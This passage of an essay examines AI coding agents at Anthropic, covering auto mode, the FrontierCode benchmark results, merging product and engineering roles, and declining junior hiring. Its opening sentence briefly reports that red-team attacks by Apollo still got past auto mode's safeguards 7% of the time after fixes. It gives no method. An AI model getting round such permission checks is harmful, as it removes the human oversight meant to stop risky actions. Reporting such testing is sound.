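Wu was right about the average reviewer, at least for obviously dangerous commands. The first version of her claim, that the team had "pretty much mitigated every attack", was too strong, because Apollo's attacks still got through 7% of the time after the fixes. Anthropic also conceded in its earlier article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

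People do pay attention when the question seems worth their time. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts. Similarly, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro says in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* that he runs three or four sessions in auto mode and looks in when he needs to, but he checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' pull requests before they go out. Judging plans, or work that will affect other people, is a much better use of human attention than approving one command after another.

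### Would a maintainer merge the code?

How much checking agents need depends on how good their code is. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark released on 27 October, tests whether agents' changes meet the standards of a codebase's maintainers. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions omit some details, as real requests do. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, a good agent should fix both. The agent in the export example fixed both only after its test failed.

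Each task has a list of weighted criteria. Some are blockers, which *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines as problems that would make a maintainer refuse the change. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026), and it scored 49.1%.

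A solution that clears every blocker can still lose marks on other criteria, so 49.1% is the minimum share of Fable 5.2's attempts that cleared them all, not the share that maintainers would merge. The share that cleared them is probably higher, but up to about half of the attempts may have had a fault that a maintainer would refuse to accept. The tasks are deliberately hard, and Cognition sells its own coding agent, Devin, but the result is still a good reason to check an agent's first attempt at a difficult change before merging it.

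FrontierCode is weaker evidence against replacing human reviewers because it grades what the agent submits, while Wu's team puts each change through automated review and tests before merging it. A fairer test of her forecast would let automated reviewers send the work back for correction, then ask maintainers what was still wrong with it.

Cognition's own quality checks give her some support. When its staff and automated tools audited the solutions the open-source projects had merged, they often found subtle cases that those solutions handled badly. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the one the project merged. In one project, an agent found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

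## How will teams, jobs and hiring change?

Wu thinks that avoiding features nobody wants is becoming a bigger part of an engineer's job. Such features can still pass every test and review. In July 2026 she told Willison that two years earlier, a product manager would typically talk to many customers, spend six months getting other teams to agree on requirements, and write a detailed specification before anyone wrote code. Now that a team can turn an idea into a working product in about a week, she thinks carrying out a specification matters a bit less in most products, while product taste and business sense matter more.

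According to O'Reilly, Wu said at AI Codecon that an engineer with taste uses code to digest a huge amount of user feedback, works out which feature would meet the need (often not the one users ask for), and makes sure the agent's work is good enough that people will love it. *Cat Wu on AI Product*, a summary of her appearance on Lenny's Podcast, gives the example of deciding which of 10,000 feature requests is worth building.

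Faster building could also make it less important to choose the right projects. A team that can finish fifty projects a year instead of two can build on a hunch, see what people use and drop the rest. Wu's team does some of this by releasing a feature to customers only after it has attracted a set number of active users inside Anthropic and kept enough of them. She said this target also makes features more polished, because people give up on anything that feels unfinished. The results can also count for more than her own taste. She saw no need for the feature that let people direct their laptops from the couch, but it became popular.

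Still, a team can't test everything. Colleagues will only try so many new features, and each one that stays makes the product harder to learn and maintain. When features take little work to build, a team can put off some decisions until it has seen people use them, but someone still has to decide which to keep.

Wu makes an exception for infrastructure, where details still matter most. This makes sense because a faulty storage change can permanently destroy records, while a team can remove an unpopular button in an afternoon.

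She also told Willison that she wanted models to have better design taste. They rely on existing best practices, which don't help much with kinds of interaction that nobody has designed yet. She hopes future models will help with those too. If they do, agents will supply part of what she calls taste. METR found that models are already improving at designing evals, which also takes judgement. The advice to rely on taste is therefore safer for the next few years than for a whole career.

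### Why the roles are merging

As building gets faster, waiting for decisions takes up a larger share of a project's total time. If an engineer waits two weeks for a product decision, a six-month project takes about 8% longer, but a one-week project takes three times as long. This gives engineers a strong reason to make product decisions themselves and product managers a strong reason to build.

Wu said the product managers on her team were a mix of engineer, designer and product manager, and most had once been full-time engineers. If they couldn't interest an engineer in an idea, they built a prototype to win one over. If a design looked slightly off, they adapted a similar page and asked someone with an eye for detail to finish it. In a May 2026 Platformer interview, *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny said everyone on the team coded, including the designer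 and a manager who hadn't programmed in 15 years.

Wu's example of a shared Claude Tag session shows how these roles fit together. Suppose the feature is a button in Cowork that repeats a finished task with new files:

1. Wu describes the idea in a Slack channel and asks Claude Tag for a first version.
2. She asks Claude Tag for a recording of the button in use. A designer watches it and tells Claude Tag to move the button.
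3. An engineer takes over the session, finishes the feature and gets it into production.
4. Anthropic's employees try it first. Customers get it only if enough employees keep using it.

All three people work on the same version instead of passing documents along. Shihipar said people also learn from watching each other use Claude, and that this reduces sloppy work. But Wu said her team was still working out how several people should steer one session. Sharing also makes it less clear who the author is, which matters on a team that holds authors responsible for bugs.

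Coding has spread well beyond Wu's team. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's non-technical employees each used AI for coding about twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month by May 2026. One salesperson spent three to four hours building a dashboard that would once have taken engineers several days. The monthly figures are averages, so a few enthusiasts could account for much of the rise.

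Anthropic now has 17 engineers for every product manager, and the ratio has been rising. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) is surprised by this because he expected product managers to have more work as software became easier to build. Wu's account suggests the ratio may be rising because engineers are doing some of that work themselves.

### Whom Wu hires, and her advice to juniors

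At AI Codecon, Wu said, "We hire for people who love polishing the user experience." She said that Claude Code's internal feedback channel got a new message every five to ten minutes, day and night, and that many of her engineers watched it and fixed problems with their own features without being asked. According to *Cat Wu on AI Product*, she thinks product taste is rare but can come from any background. Engineering experience helps people judge how hard a feature would be to build, which affects what they should build first.

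Taste is much harder to test for than coding. Felix Rieseberg, another manager at Anthropic, dropped coding interviews for his team in October because Claude did better than most candidates. He hasn't settled on a replacement. For now, he looks through portfolios for small prototypes that show taste and empathy, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them*. Other employers have been slower to give up tests. In an October survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, 62.5% of employers in the information sector required formal skills tests in the initial application.

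Wu advises junior engineers to ask Claude Code every "dumb question" they have about the codebase, check its answers with a senior engineer, and add whatever was missing to CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions for the agent. Suppose a junior engineer asks why two functions in the export code build the same file name. Claude Code answers that the second one is redundant, but a senior engineer knows that an old mobile app still depends on it. The junior engineer adds this to CLAUDE.md, and the agent is less likely to suggest deleting the function next time.

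This is good advice, mainly because of the second step. A newcomer who only asked the agent might believe a confident wrong answer, and wouldn't learn how an experienced engineer would spot the mistake. But the advice only helps people who already have a job, and it depends on senior colleagues having time to answer.

### Junior hiring at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that the junior share of technical hires had fallen sharply. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, they combined 17 in-depth interviews with employment records, AI-use logs, output measures, surveys, internal messages, calendars and interview scorecards.

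| Measure | Earlier (2024 or 2025) | Later (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Junior share of technical hires | 27% | 9% |
| Junior share of technical staff | 21% | 14% |
| Technical share of all staff | 61% | 56% |
| Share of interactive Claude sessions spent on managing agents | 10% | 22% |
| Share of technical interview assessments that mention AI tools | about 5% | about 15% |

Anthropic probably employs more junior technical people than it did in early 2025, even though their share has fallen, because the company tripled in size in a year. If it had grown from 1,000 employees to 3,000 while the shares changed as in the table, its junior technical staff would have risen from about 128 to about 235. The dates don't match exactly because the junior shares cover a longer period, but that would normally include even more growth.

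It has still become harder to enter the field. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study's statement that job postings for juniors had fallen "particularly sharply since December 2025". When Anthropic surveyed its managers in April, roughly one in three in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to hire fewer people. The change was especially sudden for performance engineers, who make software run faster; one interviewee said it happened "basically overnight".

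The study estimated how agents affected output by comparing 192 engineers who had adopted a coding agent with 74 who had not yet done so. It measured how each engineer's number of code changes shifted after adoption, and adjusted for anything that affected everyone in the same month. Output rose quickly. But engineers may have adopted the agent just as they started a big coding project, in which case the estimate would include some extra output that the agent didn't cause. The study includes the caveat that "tool adoption is not random". It also doesn't show whether the extra code was worth writing, which matters most for Wu's argument.

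### Why people have become the bottleneck

By August 2026, the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour a person worked. The study added up how long those agents' sessions ran, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed every employee worked a 40-hour week. Six hours of agent work aren't equivalent to six hours of human work, and the total may include waits of 30 minutes or less for a reply.

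Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents were waiting for a person during 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. According to Hochstein, someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read a week of agent output, far more than the 168 hours in a week. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial and serious problems equally urgently, so the person has to work out which requests matter.

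The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of the increase comes from the company growing and hiring more non-technical staff, but meeting time rose 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone. This fits Wu's account, in which agents take over implementation and people spend more time deciding what to do.

The hiring scorecards support her too. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation. This is good evidence that Anthropic changed what it looks for, but weaker evidence that product taste is the skill that matters, because judgement also includes knowing which experiment to run or when to distrust a test result. The scorecards don't show whether people hired for judgement do better work, and Anthropic's managers may have absorbed the same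 ideas as Wu.

According to the study, Anthropic's measures to protect staff include moving people into new roles, but "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires". A junior engineer who follows Wu's advice also needs time from a senior colleague who has more meetings and a queue of waiting agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Hochstein objects that if the whole industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of senior engineers.

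Rieseberg is more hopeful and argues that newer engineers can now outpace veterans. His example is two fairly new Anthropic engineers who built a graphical interface for Claude Code in a weekend. A first public version followed about eight days later. But both had already passed Anthropic's hiring process, so their success is weak evidence of how other beginners would get a first job.

### Junior hiring elsewhere

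Anthropic is an unusual employer because it can attract experienced engineers whom most companies can't afford, and because its growth makes it easier to find people other work when AI takes over a task. One team that wrote short texts for its website, such as the greetings on Claude.ai, started using AI for the writing and moved on to creating prompts and evals. A company that isn't growing may not have other work to offer.

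Anthropic also had something to gain from publishing the study. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) cites a Guardian report in which the Yale social scientist Julián Posada said the study reflected the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares" and noted that no outside auditor had assessed it. The criticism is fair, but a company trying to impress investors has less reason to stress that it offers beginners fewer openings or that its own measures won't help them.

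Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, draws on 66 interviews at 58 other US businesses that use Claude. Two-thirds of the businesses said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described eliminating someone's job (Neely, 2026, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*). Most of the businesses that cut hiring expected to grow without adding staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned.

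The sample can't show how common this is across the economy. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the businesses for their variety, and all of them were Anthropic's customers. The individual cases are still informative. One company decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. Neely objects that junior analysts learn which results to question by writing and defending those queries.

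One of the law firms took a better approach. AI now drafts some of its documents, so junior and senior lawyers review the drafts together to build the juniors' judgement, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). This resembles the second step of Wu's advice, except that the firm sets aside the senior lawyer's time for this.

National data show a smaller effect so far. TechInformed reported that a March 2026 Anthropic paper ranked computer programmers as the occupation most exposed to AI but found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers. The paper did find tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25, and *The Entry Point Is Closing* puts the slowdown at 14%. In July, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic economist Peter McCrory still saw no significant effect on the US labour market overall, though hiring of young people into exposed jobs had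 slowed.

Earlier work from Stanford had similarly found that employment of early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% in relative terms since companies began adopting it widely, according to Fortune (2025). But Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, found that job markets in exposed occupations were already getting worse before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. He told the Guardian that companies were also reversing pandemic-era hiring, and that some bosses blamed AI for cuts they might have made anyway.

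These figures cover many occupations, so they don't show how much AI has reduced hiring of junior developers. The figures and the interviews together make it likely that AI has already kept some young people from getting a first job, but the national data show no drop comparable to the fall in Anthropic's junior share.

### How fast will other companies change?

Wu talked about which skills were gaining value, and she hoped that more people would build software for themselves, their teams and their families. She did not forecast job losses when she spoke at AI Codecon or in her interview with Willison.

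Cherny went further, telling Platformer in May that the title "software engineer" could start to disappear by the end of 2026, as engineers, designers and product managers merged into something like a "builder". He expected some companies to need fewer engineers and others many more. Overall, he predicted that 100 times more people would write code or use agents to write it.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a different view in their November essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that someone can verify and its performance on open-ended work. That supports Wu's emphasis on taste, since no test can show in advance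 which feature is worth building.

Cherny accepts part of their case. He said that coding was "solved" only for the kind he does, on small and fairly new codebases, and that companies have to change all their business processes to get the full benefit. He compared AI with the tractor, which took about 70 years to overtake the horse on American farms, but he thinks AI adoption is happening "on a speed run". So he disagrees with them mainly about how quickly organisations can adapt.

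Cherny's forecast about the job title looks premature, since Anthropic still counted engineers and product managers separately in its own study in October. But he said only that the title "could start to" disappear, which is hard to disprove. The work has clearly begun to merge at Anthropic. Elsewhere, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view fits better. Anthropic's customers said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it, which takes much longer than buying a subscription.

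But companies can cut hiring much faster than they can reorganise. Neely points out that a hiring freeze needs no announcement or consultation, and nobody is there to push back. Slow organisational change may therefore protect people who already have jobs but do little for those looking for their first.
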